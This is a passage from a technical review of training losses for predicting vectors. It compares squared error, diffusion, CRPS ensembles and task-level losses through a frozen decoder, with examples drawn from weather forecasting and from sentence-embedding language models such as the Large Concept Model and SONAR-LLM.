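The interpolant version was the most accurate, ahead of GenCast for about the first seven days and level with it afterwards. The diffusion version roughly matched GenCast. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days 8 to 10, and it was trained for twice as many steps as the other two. Its ensembles also spread too little. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the term pulling samples towards the truth dominates training and the term pushing them apart is too weak.

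Ensembles don't always have too little spread. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained three small networks in 2.7 days on one graphics processor, compared with 160 days on Google's specialised chips for GenCast. The randomness comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and stays on during forecasts. Cheon trained first with a root-mean-square-error loss and no ensemble, then with CRPS on pairs of dropout samples. The ensemble's spread then matched its error to within about 1%, and for temperature and humidity the strength of each member's waves stayed within 2.5% of ERA5 up to day 10.

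On 2022 weather, Sonny-ENS had an 8.3% lower CRPS than ENS over days 1 to 10. Part of that lead comes from its starting data, because it began from ERA5 while ENS began from the analysis available at forecast time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from an operational analysis too, its CRPS rose by 9–14% on day 1 but changed by less than 1.5% after day 10. Two larger models with finer grids had lower CRPS than Sonny-ENS. GenCast's was 2.8% lower when it also started from ERA5, and that of FGN, a Google model trained on CRPS, was 6.3% lower.

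Five days before the English heatwave of July 2022, the average of an ensemble's 51 members put the temperature over England and northern France 7.7 °C above normal. The actual figure was 9.35 °C. The average was too mild, as a squared-error forecast would be, but the members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above normal, so the ensemble's range included the actual temperature.

### What these methods cost

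Sampling can be slow. A diffusion model that draws 100 samples in 20 steps each runs its network 2,000 times. In time-series tests by Zhang and colleagues, a separate diffusion model took 28.5 seconds to do this, while a single regression forecast took 0.002 seconds. Their own model, which runs its large network once and repeats only a small denoising head, took 0.42 seconds. Using fewer steps saves time but can make the model produce the average again, as in the two-step ball example.

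Adding squared error to an adversarial loss stabilises training but removes the variety, because squared error penalises any variation in the output. In street-scene tests by Lee and colleagues, a network trained with an adversarial loss plus absolute error produced convincing images that were almost identical whatever the noise. Such a network is no use to someone who wants to see the alternatives, but it can still score well on perceptual quality as Blau and Michaeli define it, because one sharp image per input may be enough to match the overall distribution. Blau and Michaeli recommend the same mixture of losses as a way to choose a point on their trade-off between distortion and perceptual quality.

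Lee and colleagues apply the squared error to statistics of several samples. They first train a separate network to predict the mean and variance of the target, then penalise the generator when its samples' mean and variance differ from the predictions. For the ball, the predicted mean is 0 and the variance 1, and a generator that picks either edge at random matches both. In a simpler version, the squared error compares the average of K samples with the true target. This cuts the penalty on the samples' variance to 1/K of what it was but doesn't remove it.

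Mixtures and multi-head networks need K, the number of components or heads, to be set before training, when the number of possible outcomes is unknown. If K is too small, the model averages some outcomes together, and if it is too large, heads get too little training. Liu and colleagues found that the best single head improved as they added heads, but got worse with five, which gave 15 outputs including the pairwise averages, so they used four.

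Predicting categories requires a similar choice about how finely to divide the target. Rounding a number between −1 and +1 to the middle of one of 20 equal bins adds an average squared error of about 0.0008. Finer bins add less error but leave fewer examples in each. Plain cross-entropy also penalizes a miss in the neighbouring bin as much as one at the far end. With a codebook, the predictor never receives detail that the autoencoder discards. Because the autoencoder usually learns to reproduce the image, its codes may preserve the texture of the screen and lose a small ball in front of it.

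## What a model learns when it is trained through the task

A loss on the whole distribution of targets also trains the model on details that nobody will use, such as the texture of the screen in front of the ball. If the user only wants to know where the ball went, a task-level loss can score only that. The predictor still returns a single vector and needs no sampling.

### How the training signal reaches the vector

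One training step works like this:

1. The predictor f reads the input x and returns a vector v = f(x).
2. The decoder reads v and gives every possible outcome t a probability q(t|v).
3. The loss is −log q(t|v) for the outcome that occurred.
4. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each number of v would change the loss, and passes this gradient on to the weights of f.

The loss does not include the target vector y. When t is a sentence, the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, each given v and the true tokens before it. Dragunov and colleagues train SONAR-LLM this way.

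The simplest decoder gives each outcome k its own vector wₖ, scores the outcome by the dot product wₖ·v, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

q(k|v) = exp(wₖ·v) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·v).

Most language models end in a layer of this kind. The gradients of the two losses with respect to v are

squared error: 2(v − y)

task-level loss: Σₖ q(k|v) wₖ − wₜ.

A gradient step on squared error moves v straight towards the sampled target y, reducing every difference between them. A gradient step on the task-level loss moves v towards the vector of the true outcome and away from the average of all outcome vectors, weighted by the decoder's current probabilities. This second step shrinks to zero as q(t|v) approaches 1, however far v is from y.

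Some directions have no effect on the task-level loss. Suppose a move along a direction δ changes every outcome's score by the same amount c. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same, and the gradient along δ is Σₖ q(k|v) c − c = 0. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, prove that a softmax decoder ignores these directions and no others, and that with K outcomes at most K − 1 independent directions affect its output. A yes/no softmax decoder that reads a 1,024-number vector therefore responds to only one direction, while squared error trains the predictor on all 1,024.

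Squared error therefore doesn't reliably show whether a prediction will produce the right outcome. Suppose a decoder answers "yes" when the first number in v is positive and "no" otherwise. If that number should be 0.1 and the model predicts −0.1, the squared error is only 0.04, but the answer is wrong. An error of 10 in any other number adds 100 to the squared error and doesn't change the answer. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, make the same point about text generators that work with continuous vectors, where a predicted vector can be close to the true one and still decode to the wrong word.

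Part of the signal can also be lost on the way back through the decoder. If there are 50,000 words and v has 1,000 numbers, no change in v can adjust each word's score separately. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95–99% of the norm of the gradient on the scores never reaches v in several families of language models. They also trained eight models that were identical except for the width of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 numbers. The widest reached the narrowest one's final loss about 16 times sooner. But a narrow output layer also restricts the probabilities a model can express, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lost gradient.

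Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, ran a cleaner test that removed directions only from the gradient sent to the rest of the network, leaving the output layer and its updates intact. The experiments did not establish that the ordinary loss of gradient does any harm. Murugan notes that the part of the gradient that doesn't reach the rest of the network still trains the output layer. With a frozen decoder, that part trains nothing, and these experiments don't cover that case.

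### What the expected loss measures

For one input x, the vector v is fixed while the outcome t varies according to p(t|x), so the expected loss is the cross-entropy −Σₜ p(t|x) log q(t|v). As with categories, it splits into the entropy of the true probabilities and a KL divergence:

E[−log q(t|v) | x] = H(p(t|x)) + KL(p(t|x) ‖ q(t|v)).

The entropy H does not depend on v, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. This divergence is never negative, because the logarithm is concave and so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ log Σ q = 0. Training therefore moves v towards the values where the decoder's probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the true ones.

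A classifier can output any list of probabilities, but here the probabilities come from decoding v, and the decoder may not be able to produce the right ones for any v. The KL divergence can be zero at many values of v or at none, whereas the removable part of squared error, ‖m − v‖², is zero only when v is the conditional mean m.

The entropy depends on which outcome the engineer chooses. If the ball is red wherever it reappears, the entropy of its colour is zero, even though the conditional variance of the frame is large.

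### Three positions

Suppose the ball can reappear at the left edge, the right edge or the centre, where the screen has a gap. The vectors for these positions are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For this input, left and right are equally likely and the centre never occurs. The decoder is a softmax of the dot products between v and the three position vectors. One task is to report the position. Another is to report only whether the ball is at an edge or in the centre, so the probability of "edge" is q(left) + q(right).

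| Vector v | Mean squared error | Loss on "which position" | Loss on "edge or centre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the average of the targets | 1 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| (−1, 0), the left target | 2 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| (0, −3), neither | 10 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Lowest possible | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

At the average, all three scores are 0, so the decoder gives each position, including the centre, a probability of ⅓. The loss on the position is log 3 = 1.10. At (0, −3), the scores are 0 for left, 0 for right and −3 for the centre, which gives probabilities of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The loss is −log 0.488 = 0.72, just above the entropy, log 2 = 0.69. Yet this vector is farther from each target than the targets are from each other, and its squared error is ten times that of the average.

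The gradients show how training gets there from v = (0, 0). When the ball turns up on the left, the task-level loss moves v in the direction (−1, −⅓), and when it turns up on the right, in the direction (1, −⅓). Over many examples the horizontal components cancel, but the vertical components add up and move v away from the centre's vector. Under squared error the two steps are exactly opposite, so v stays at (0, 0).

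The loss keeps falling as v moves down, so no finite vector reaches the floor, but the improvements soon become tiny. At (0, −3), moving another unit down lowers the loss by about 0.015, while moving a unit sideways raises it by 0.43. The appendix of Santoso and colleagues shows that the curvature of the loss in any direction is the variance, under the decoder's current probabilities, of the changes that a step in that direction makes to the outcomes' scores. Close to its optimum, the task-level loss therefore behaves like a squared error with a separate weight for each direction, and the weight is large only where a mistake would change the odds between outcomes that are still plausible.

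### When all plausible targets share one outcome

If every plausible target leads to the same outcome, the entropy is zero and any vector that the decoder maps confidently to that outcome is optimal. For "edge or centre", the vectors (−10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, −10) all have losses below 0.0001, although only the first two vectors specify a side.

The starting point of v determines which of these it approaches during training. For an outcome that groups several positions, each step moves v towards the average of the group's vectors, weighted by the decoder's current probabilities within the group, so a vector that already leans left moves further left. From (−1, 0), the next step goes left and down, whereas a step on the exact-position loss would move it back towards the middle. From (0, 0), the step goes straight down. A model trained on the coarse outcome may keep a sharp answer, but the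 loss does not guarantee this.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, provide evidence that networks often keep distinctions that the loss doesn't reward. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, merged the classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained an image classifier on the merged labels. The vectors in its last layer shrank to almost one point per merged label, but the vectors for each label still formed two clusters, even after 1,000 passes through the data. By clustering the vectors and fitting a linear classifier to the clusters, they recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same network achieves when trained on the original labels. The experiment shows that a network can retain detail that is visible in its input, such as whether a photograph shows an aeroplane or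 a dog. It doesn't test whether a network commits to one of several futures that the input leaves open.

An engineer can also merge outcomes on purpose. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) did this for language models in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. In "this sticker can be placed here", "attached" or "put" would fit as well as "placed", so they replaced part of the usual loss on such words with the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the suitable words. This is the "edge or centre" loss with words in place of positions. They continued training nine language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models' sentence vectors then matched human judgments of similarity better than after ordinary training on the same text, and the models did better on questions about scientific facts, though not on common-sense questions. Random sets of words worked less well than synonyms, so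 the gain came from the meaning of the sets. Overall, the models became slightly worse at predicting the exact text.

### When the outcomes differ and the decoder can express their odds

If the plausible targets lead to different outcomes, the best vector is the one from which the decoder computes the right odds. With the three positions, the ratio q(right)/q(left) is exp(2v₁), where v₁ is the first number in v, so the best v₁ is half the logarithm of the odds of right to left. If the ball goes right nine times out of ten, the best v₁ is ½ log 9 = 1.10, which lies beyond the right edge, while the conditional mean is 0.8. At 99 to 1, the best v₁ is 2.30 and the mean is 0.98. The second number, v₂, becomes more and more negative to exclude the centre.

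Similar results hold for simplified language models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites a proof by Thrampoulidis (2024) that, in a linear model with fixed context vectors, gradient descent fits the differences between the scores of the possible next words to their log odds. Meanwhile, the weights keep growing in a direction that separates the possible words from the impossible ones. This is the same pattern as (0, −3), except that the decoder is trained instead of v.

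A vector that encodes odds can look like a mistake to a reader who judges it by its distance from real embeddings. A nearest-neighbour search for (0, −3) among the three positions returns a tie between left and right, both more than three units away, yet the vector contains nearly all the information the input gives about the position.

### When the decoder cannot express the odds

Adding a fourth position below the others, at (0, −1), changes the result, even though this position also never occurs for this input. The vector (0, −3) now gives most of the probability to the new position, and its loss rises from 0.72 to 3.10. The scores of the centre and the new position are negatives of each other, so lowering one raises the other. The lowest loss is log 4 = 1.39, at (0, 0), where the decoder gives each of the four positions a probability of ¼. The vector that minimizes the task-level loss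 is therefore the average again, and half of the probability goes to positions where the ball never appears.

Adding a third number to each vector solves this. With left and right at (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the other two positions at (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, −1), v = (0, 0, 3) has a loss of 0.70. More generally, *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* proves that if any k of a large set of outcomes may be equally likely, a softmax decoder can represent every such combination once v has at least 2k numbers. This assumes that the outcome vectors are well placed and the predictor can produce any v. A slightly inaccurate predictor needs a longer v.

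The same work tested this on a small transformer trained on text in which the true next-word probabilities were known. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the KL divergence was higher for those that more words could follow, and the model erred by giving probability to words that never followed. Longer vectors helped with ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference where only one word could follow, as the theory predicts.

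The outcome vectors in that experiment could adjust during training, but a frozen decoder's cannot. A decoder that learned only to rebuild a sentence from its own embedding was never trained to give two different sentences equal probability, so a vector that makes it do so may exist but isn't guaranteed. The decoders in such systems are also deep networks, so the 2k rule doesn't apply to them directly. Dot products can still be a fair approximation at the last step. In the text generator that Du and Ma examined, a linear map applied to each word's vector chose the same word as the full decoder 97% of the time.

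### Squared error as a special case

Squared error itself is a task-level loss with a particularly limited decoder, the fixed-spread normal distribution that Winkler and colleagues described. Let the task outcome be the target vector y, with n numbers, and let the decoder give it a normal distribution centred on v with a fixed variance σ² in every direction. Then

−log q(y|v) = ‖y − v‖²/(2σ²) + (n/2) log(2πσ²).

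The last term doesn't depend on v, and the factor 1/(2σ²) doesn't affect where the minimum lies. Minimising this loss over v is therefore the same as minimising squared error, and the best v is the conditional mean. The gradient, (v − y)/σ², is the squared-error gradient up to a constant. Every shift of v shifts the whole distribution, so with this decoder the loss is sensitive to errors in every direction of v.

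On this view, the model predicts the average because its decoder cannot express the odds. For any v, a normal distribution of fixed width has one peak. It can't give high probability to both edges and low probability to the space between them, so the midpoint gives the lowest expected loss. Changing the variance doesn't help if it stays the same for every v. The result depends on which distributions the decoder can produce. Cross-entropy can therefore fail in the same way, as the fourth position showed, while squared error on one-hot vectors does recover the odds.

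### Sufficient vectors

So far the decoder was given. An engineer may also want to know whether v still contains what matters, whichever decoder reads it. A vector v = f(x) is a sufficient representation for the outcome t if

p(t|v) = p(t|x)

for every input x, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Once v is known, x then adds nothing about t. Equivalently, some function h turns v into the true probabilities, h(f(x)) = p(·|x). The function can be as complicated as necessary. The definition allows v to drop anything that doesn't change the odds of t, such as the screen's texture, and also allows v to keep it. A vector that is sufficient for the ball's exact position is automatically sufficient for "edge or centre", but the reverse does not hold.

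Sufficiency splits the KL divergence in two. Averaged over all inputs,

E[KL(p(t|x) ‖ q(t|v))] = E[KL(p(t|x) ‖ p(t|v))] + E[KL(p(t|v) ‖ q(t|v))].

The first term on the right is the information the predictor discarded, and it is zero exactly when v is sufficient. The second is the decoder's failure to use the information in v. Adding the entropy gives the three-part loss that Santoso and colleagues derive, which consists of ambiguity in the input, loss in the representation and mismatch in the decoder.

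Hong (2026) proves the corresponding result for language models in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. A latent, the vector that summarises the text so far, allows the best possible next-token loss only if it determines the next-token probabilities. Otherwise, every decoder's loss exceeds the best possible by at least the first term above. Suppose the ball goes right 90% of the time for one kind of input and 10% of the time for another, the two kinds are equally common, and the predictor returns the same vector for both. The best any decoder can do is predict 50:50, with a loss of 0.69. If the predictor returned a different vector for each kind, a decoder could reach 0.33.

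The converse fails, because a sufficient vector can still have a high loss under a particular decoder, as the conditional mean does in the three-position example. If the probabilities are p(left), p(right) and p(centre), the mean is (p(right) − p(left), p(centre)). All three probabilities follow from these two numbers because they add up to 1, so the mean is sufficient for the position. The vector (0, 0) did badly only because the decoder treated it as complete uncertainty. A new decoder trained on the predicted means could decode it correctly as "left or right, equally likely". Adding the fourth position makes this impossible, because (0, 0) is then also the mean when the ball is equally likely to be in the centre or below. Retraining the decoder on the predictions is therefore a useful test of a squared-error model. If the task-level loss falls to an acceptable level, the average had kept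 enough information and only the decoder was wrong.

Santoso and colleagues give a simpler example of an unreadable but sufficient representation. Two coin tosses are stored as two vectors in swapped order. A decoder that must predict each toss from the vector in the same position does no better than chance, while a decoder that sees both vectors makes no errors. A low task-level loss on fresh data thus puts an upper limit on how much information is missing, but a high loss doesn't show that any information is missing.

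They also tested how much the choice of loss affects what information a network keeps. The network read sentences with extra symbols inserted by a reversible rule, so the input still determined the clean sentence. It produced one vector for each byte (roughly, each letter). They trained one version to predict the clean text from these vectors through a softmax decoder. They trained another, with the same architecture, using squared error to give clean and corrupted copies of a sentence the same vectors. Both had an extra loss term that kept the vectors spread out. They then used the vectors to match each corrupted sentence to its original among 40,000. The version trained to predict text succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and the other less than 1%.

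Santoso and colleagues attribute this to the targets rather than to the difference between cross-entropy and squared error. They argue that the text is fixed, whereas the other version had to match vectors from the network being trained, so it could agree with itself without keeping the sentences apart. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. In a related test with natural spelling errors, a speech synthesiser got 21.5% of words wrong when trained on frozen vectors from a text-trained network, and 99.2% when the vectors came from a network trained mainly on agreement. Those two networks also differed in other parts of their training. A synthesiser trained end to end got 10.9% wrong, so even the text-trained network's vectors weren't the best input for speech synthesis, which that network had not been trained to do.

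### The coordinates are not fixed

Sufficiency leaves open which numbers represent the odds. Let G be any invertible matrix, replace v by Gv, and replace each outcome vector wₖ by (G⁻¹)ᵀwₖ. Every score stays the same, because

((G⁻¹)ᵀwₖ)·(Gv) = wₖ·(G⁻¹Gv) = wₖ·v,

and so do the probabilities and the loss. Multiplying v by 10 and dividing the position vectors by 10 turns (0, −3) into (0, −30). The loss on the position is still 0.72, while the squared error against the original targets rises from 10 to 901. Hong concludes that the token loss can determine a latent only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

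Two models with the same probabilities can still have different internal vectors v, but a softmax decoder limits how much they can differ. For such a decoder, log[q(j|v)/q(k|v)] = (wⱼ − wₖ)·v, so the probabilities determine v in every direction that affects the decoder's output. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover a language model's internal vector from its output probabilities, up to a linear transformation. If the differences between outcome vectors span the whole space of v, which requires more outcomes than numbers in v, two models with identical probabilities must have vectors related by an invertible linear map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) credits this theorem to Roeder and colleagues (2021).

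Models that output nearly identical probabilities can still arrange their vectors quite differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two such models, with a small KL divergence between their outputs, by swapping clusters of vectors together with the outcome vectors that belong to them.

Separately trained networks end up with different coordinates in practice. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) collected the internal vectors of about 1,700 image models on eight standard datasets. Changing the architecture, the training data, the objective or only the random seed can give vectors with similar content but incompatible geometry, so a decoder from one model can't simply be used on the vectors of another. The distance between two predictors' vectors is meaningless unless the predictors share a decoder or someone has first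 fitted a map between their vectors.

A frozen decoder removes most of this freedom. Its outcome vectors can't change to compensate for a change of coordinates, so the right probabilities completely determine v in the directions the decoder reads. v can still vary in the directions the decoder ignores. This doesn't harm a single prediction, but Hong proves that errors in those directions can accumulate when a model repeatedly takes its own vectors as input.

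## Sentence prediction compared under three losses

Researchers have tried three losses for predicting the embedding of the next sentence in a text: squared error, diffusion and a task-level loss. All three attempts used SONAR embeddings, so they share the strengths and faults of SONAR's encoder and decoder.

### The SONAR encoder and decoder

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from NLLB 1B, a translation network with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The decoder of such a network normally reads a separate vector for each token of the source sentence. *SONAR* averages these vectors into a single sentence embedding and gives the decoder only that embedding. The average is over the tokens of one sentence, not over alternative sentences.

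They trained the network on a weighted sum of three losses:

translation loss + 0.1 · squared error between translations + 0.01 · reconstruction loss.

The translation loss trains the decoder to translate a sentence from its embedding alone. The squared error pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together. The reconstruction loss trains the network to restore a sentence from a corrupted copy.

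The choice of losses determines what the vector stores. When Duquenne and colleagues gave plain copying the same weight as translation, the decoder rebuilt sentences almost word for word, scoring 94.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. But sentences with the same meaning in different languages then had very different vectors. In a hard test of matching sentences to their translations, the error rate was 65.7%, compared with 19.6% for the translation loss alone. The final mixture cut the error rate to 15.2%, but its BLEU for rebuilding sentences averaged only 32.4 over 200 languages, or 41.7 after further training of the decoder. English scored 70 to 80 in later tests. When SONAR rebuilds a sentence, it usually keeps the meaning but changes a few words. For example, "in its early days" becomes "in its early stages".

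Averages of paraphrase embeddings should decode well because the embeddings lie close together, and the decoder's further training also helps. Duquenne and colleagues picked random points between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to write one of the two from each point. The training therefore included blends of embeddings with the same meaning, but not of embeddings with different meanings.

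### Squared error against diffusion

In December 2024, Barrault and colleagues at Meta published the Large Concept Model, which treats each sentence as one "concept". They compared five versions with about 1.6 billion parameters each, trained for 250,000 steps on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each version takes the SONAR embeddings of the sentences so far and predicts the embedding of the next sentence, while SONAR's encoder and decoder stay frozen.

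One version is a 32-layer transformer trained with squared error. Two use diffusion and produce an embedding in 40 denoising steps. The "one tower" version uses a single network, and the "two towers" version uses one network for the context and another for denoising. The last two build the embedding as a sum of 64 codebook entries, starting with a coarse approximation and adding finer corrections. At each step, one predicts the index of the next entry with cross-entropy, and the other predicts the remainder with squared error and then picks an entry close to it.

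For the main test, the researchers gave each model the true preceding sentences and scored its next sentence in several ways:

- **Distance** is the squared distance between the predicted and the true embedding.
- **Distance after re-encoding** is the same distance after SONAR has decoded the prediction into text and encoded that text again. If a predicted vector lies where no real sentence has its embedding, decoding has to move it.
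- **Contrastive accuracy** is the share of other sentences in the batch that lie farther from the prediction than the true next sentence does.
- **Mutual information** is how much the ten preceding sentences raise the log-probability per token that GPT-2, a small older language model, gives to the decoded sentence.

They then trained each model further to write stories on request and compared their stories with reference stories. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share. The coherence score comes from a classifier that tells real documents from copies with their sentences shuffled. In the table, the first four scores are for C4, a collection of ordinary web text.

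| Model | Distance | After re-encoding | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information | ROUGE-L, stories | Coherence, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | −0.105 | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, one tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 1.110 | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two towers | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| Codebooks, squared error | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 0.715 | 30.87 | 0.847 |
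| Codebooks, cross-entropy | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 0.359 | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary token-level model | – | – | – | – | 34.88 | 0.984 |

The squared-error model has the smallest distance to the true embedding, which it was trained to minimize. It loses this lead after re-encoding and comes last on every other measure. Its mutual information is negative, meaning GPT-2 assigns its sentences slightly lower probability in their context than on their own. The context makes the one-tower model's sentences about three times as probable per token, if the logarithms are natural. Barrault and colleagues found the same pattern on short stories, Wikipedia and books, and chose the two-tower diffusion model to scale up to 7 billion parameters.

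### How well averaging explains the result

Barrault and colleagues suggest that when many next sentences are plausible, the squared-error model produces their average, which may not correspond to any sentence. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

The re-encoding scores fit it well. Suppose the squared-error model has reached the conditional mean m, and let r be the embedding of the sentence that the decoder writes from it. The expected squared distance from r to the true embedding is then

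‖r − m‖² + V,

where V is the conditional variance. On C4, V would be 0.204 and the total 0.261, so ‖r − m‖² would be about 0.057. The decoded sentence would therefore lie much closer to the average than a real next sentence usually does. This is what one would expect from a bland sentence that fits many contexts, which is never very far from the truth but has little to do with the particular story. It would explain how the squared-error model can match diffusion on distance after re-encoding and still have such low mutual information.

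A perfect sampler has twice the squared error of the conditional mean, but the one-tower diffusion model's squared error was only 1.33 to 1.41 times that of the squared-error model on the four test sets. Unless the squared-error model's predictions were far from the conditional mean, the diffusion samples must vary less than real next sentences. One likely reason is guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the influence of the context and reduces variety.

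Barrault and colleagues also trained the two-tower model with seven different noise schedules, which determine how much of the training happens at each noise level. On C4, contrastive accuracy rose with the distance between the predicted and true embeddings across all seven schedules, from 70.6% at a distance of 0.252 to 80.3% at 0.307. So even among diffusion models, those with predictions closer to the true embedding were worse at singling out the true sentence.

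Of the two codebook models, the one trained with squared error wrote better stories than the one trained with cross-entropy. This is consistent with the explanation, because the squared-error model predicts only the remainder left by the entries already chosen, and each choice rules out some of the possible sentences. The average therefore narrows at every step, much as it does in diffusion. Blurring seems to depend on whether the model selects one option along the way. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy version did worse because exact entry numbers are harder to predict.

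Some of the gap may have another cause, since SONAR vectors can be fragile, meaning that a small change in the vector drastically alters the decoded sentence. An ordinary prediction error could then ruin a sentence even if only one continuation were possible. Barrault and colleagues measured fragility by adding noise to the embeddings of 50 million text fragments and decoding them. Links, references, identifiers and numbers were typically the most fragile. Longer sentences degraded more than short ones, and a decoder trained on noisy vectors degraded more slowly.

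Repetition also raises mutual information, because a sentence that paraphrases an earlier one is easy to predict from the context. On C4, the one-tower model's predictions were 2.24 times as similar to their closest earlier sentence as the true next sentence was, compared with 1.96 times for squared error. But repetition can't fully explain the differences in mutual information, because the cross-entropy codebook model repeated less than the squared-error model, at 1.81 times, and still had higher mutual information.

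Averaging is still the best explanation of the whole pattern. It could be tested directly by drawing many diffusion samples for one context, averaging them and checking whether the average is close to the squared-error prediction, as it was in the fluid simulations.

### Training through the frozen decoder

Dragunov and colleagues kept the idea of predicting one sentence vector at a time but replaced the loss. Let eₜ be the SONAR embedding of sentence t, and let sₜ,ᵢ be its i-th token. Their model, SONAR-LLM, predicts a vector êₜ from e₁ to eₜ₋₁, and its loss for a document is

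−Σₜ Σᵢ log q(sₜ,ᵢ | êₜ, sₜ,₁, …, sₜ,ᵢ₋₁),

where q is the probability that SONAR's frozen decoder gives to the token. During training, the decoder receives the true earlier tokens of the sentence, whatever it would have written itself, and the predictor receives the true embeddings of the earlier sentences. This practice is called teacher forcing.

The decoder writes one token at a time, so a single vector could in principle lead to different sentences without blending them. Suppose the story about the daisy continues with either "Her name was Daisy" or "A bee landed on her", with equal probability. Given a suitable vector, the decoder would assign a probability of ½ each to "Her" and "A" as the first word, then complete the sentence it had begun. As with the ball's position, the task-level loss favours a vector that allows both sentences, if the decoder can use one.

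Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM, a squared-error model, a two-tower diffusion model and an ordinary token-level language model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories. They used five sizes and trained each model three times with different random seeds. The sizes range from 39 million to 900 million parameters, as counted for the token-level model. The largest SONAR-LLM and squared-error models have about 700 million trainable parameters because they don't train the token embeddings or the decoder. The researchers used Meta's code for the squared-error and diffusion models.

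Each model then continued 512 stories from their first two sentences, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o graded the continuations. The table gives the average scores at the largest size, with the token-level model using beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts at once.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
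| Diffusion, two towers | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| SONAR-LLM (task-level loss) | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Token-level model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

The comparison between SONAR-LLM and the squared-error model best isolates the effect of the loss. The two have the same network configuration, training stories and decoder, so the loss is the most likely reason coherence rises from 1.3 with squared error to 6.0 with SONAR-LLM. The learning rates differ, but Dragunov and colleagues tried two for every model and kept the better one. Diffusion came close to SONAR-LLM only on creativity.

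SONAR-LLM predicted single sentences about as well as the token-level model. When predicting the third sentence of a story, both scored a ROUGE-L of 39.4 against the real sentence, compared with 31.2 for diffusion and 26.1 for squared error. With half of the story as context, SONAR-LLM scored 35.2 and the token-level model 35.7. SONAR-LLM's lower grades for whole stories suggest that its problems arise over several sentences, but word overlap and a judge's grades are too different as measures to be sure.

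The researchers also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on textbooks, Wikipedia and news, and had them summarise news articles. On XSum, where the reference is usually a single sentence in new words, the token-level model had a ROUGE-L of 20.2, SONAR-LLM 18.5 and diffusion 12.0. On CNN/DailyMail, where good summaries copy more from the article, the token-level model scored 19.3, SONAR-LLM 15.5, diffusion 10.1 and squared error 7.8. SONAR tends to reword text, which may explain why copying is harder for a model that writes through its decoder.

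Finally, they let the weights of SONAR's decoder change during training. The validation loss fell by more than 10%, but the summaries did not improve significantly. A lower task-level loss therefore need not produce better text, and the loss can't replace a test of the final use. After further training on finding a number hidden in a long text, the model with the adjustable decoder found the exact number 41% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model with the frozen decoder. This fits the fragility results, in which numbers and identifiers were among the first to be lost.

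### How far the comparison reaches

The task-level loss has a large advantage over squared error on both stories and summaries. Its advantage over diffusion is less certain, because diffusion did much better in Meta's own tests. There the two-tower model's ROUGE-L on stories was within 1.3 points of an ordinary token-level model's, while on TinyStories its coherence was 2.9 against 8.1. The two studies used different training data and measures, and Meta's diffusion models were larger. Barrault and colleagues also found that diffusion output is sensitive to sampling settings, such as the amount of starting noise, and settings that suit web text may not suit children's stories. A fair comparison would add the task-level loss to Meta's original experiment, with the same data and 1.6 billion parameters.

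TinyStories is also an easy test of ambiguity, because its simple language and familiar plots probably make the next sentence easier to guess than in a news report or a scientific article. All the experiments were in English, and no human graded the stories. Dragunov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has biases, though a bias would have to be very strong to produce a gap as wide as the one between 1.3 and 6.0.

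The token-level model remains ahead of SONAR-LLM, and more parameters may not change that. Dragunov and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's validation loss as its size grew. The curves level off at 1.04 for the token-level model and 1.70 for SONAR-LLM. If both models split text into the same tokens, so that their losses are on the same scale, SONAR-LLM would stay behind at any size. However, the fit covers only five sizes and one kind of text.

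In return, a sentence-level model needs less computation to process long texts. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token-level model beyond about 4,096 tokens. They assume sentences of 60 tokens, whereas Barrault and colleagues assume 10 to 20. With shorter sentences, a text of the same length contains more of them, so the saving would start only at a longer text length.

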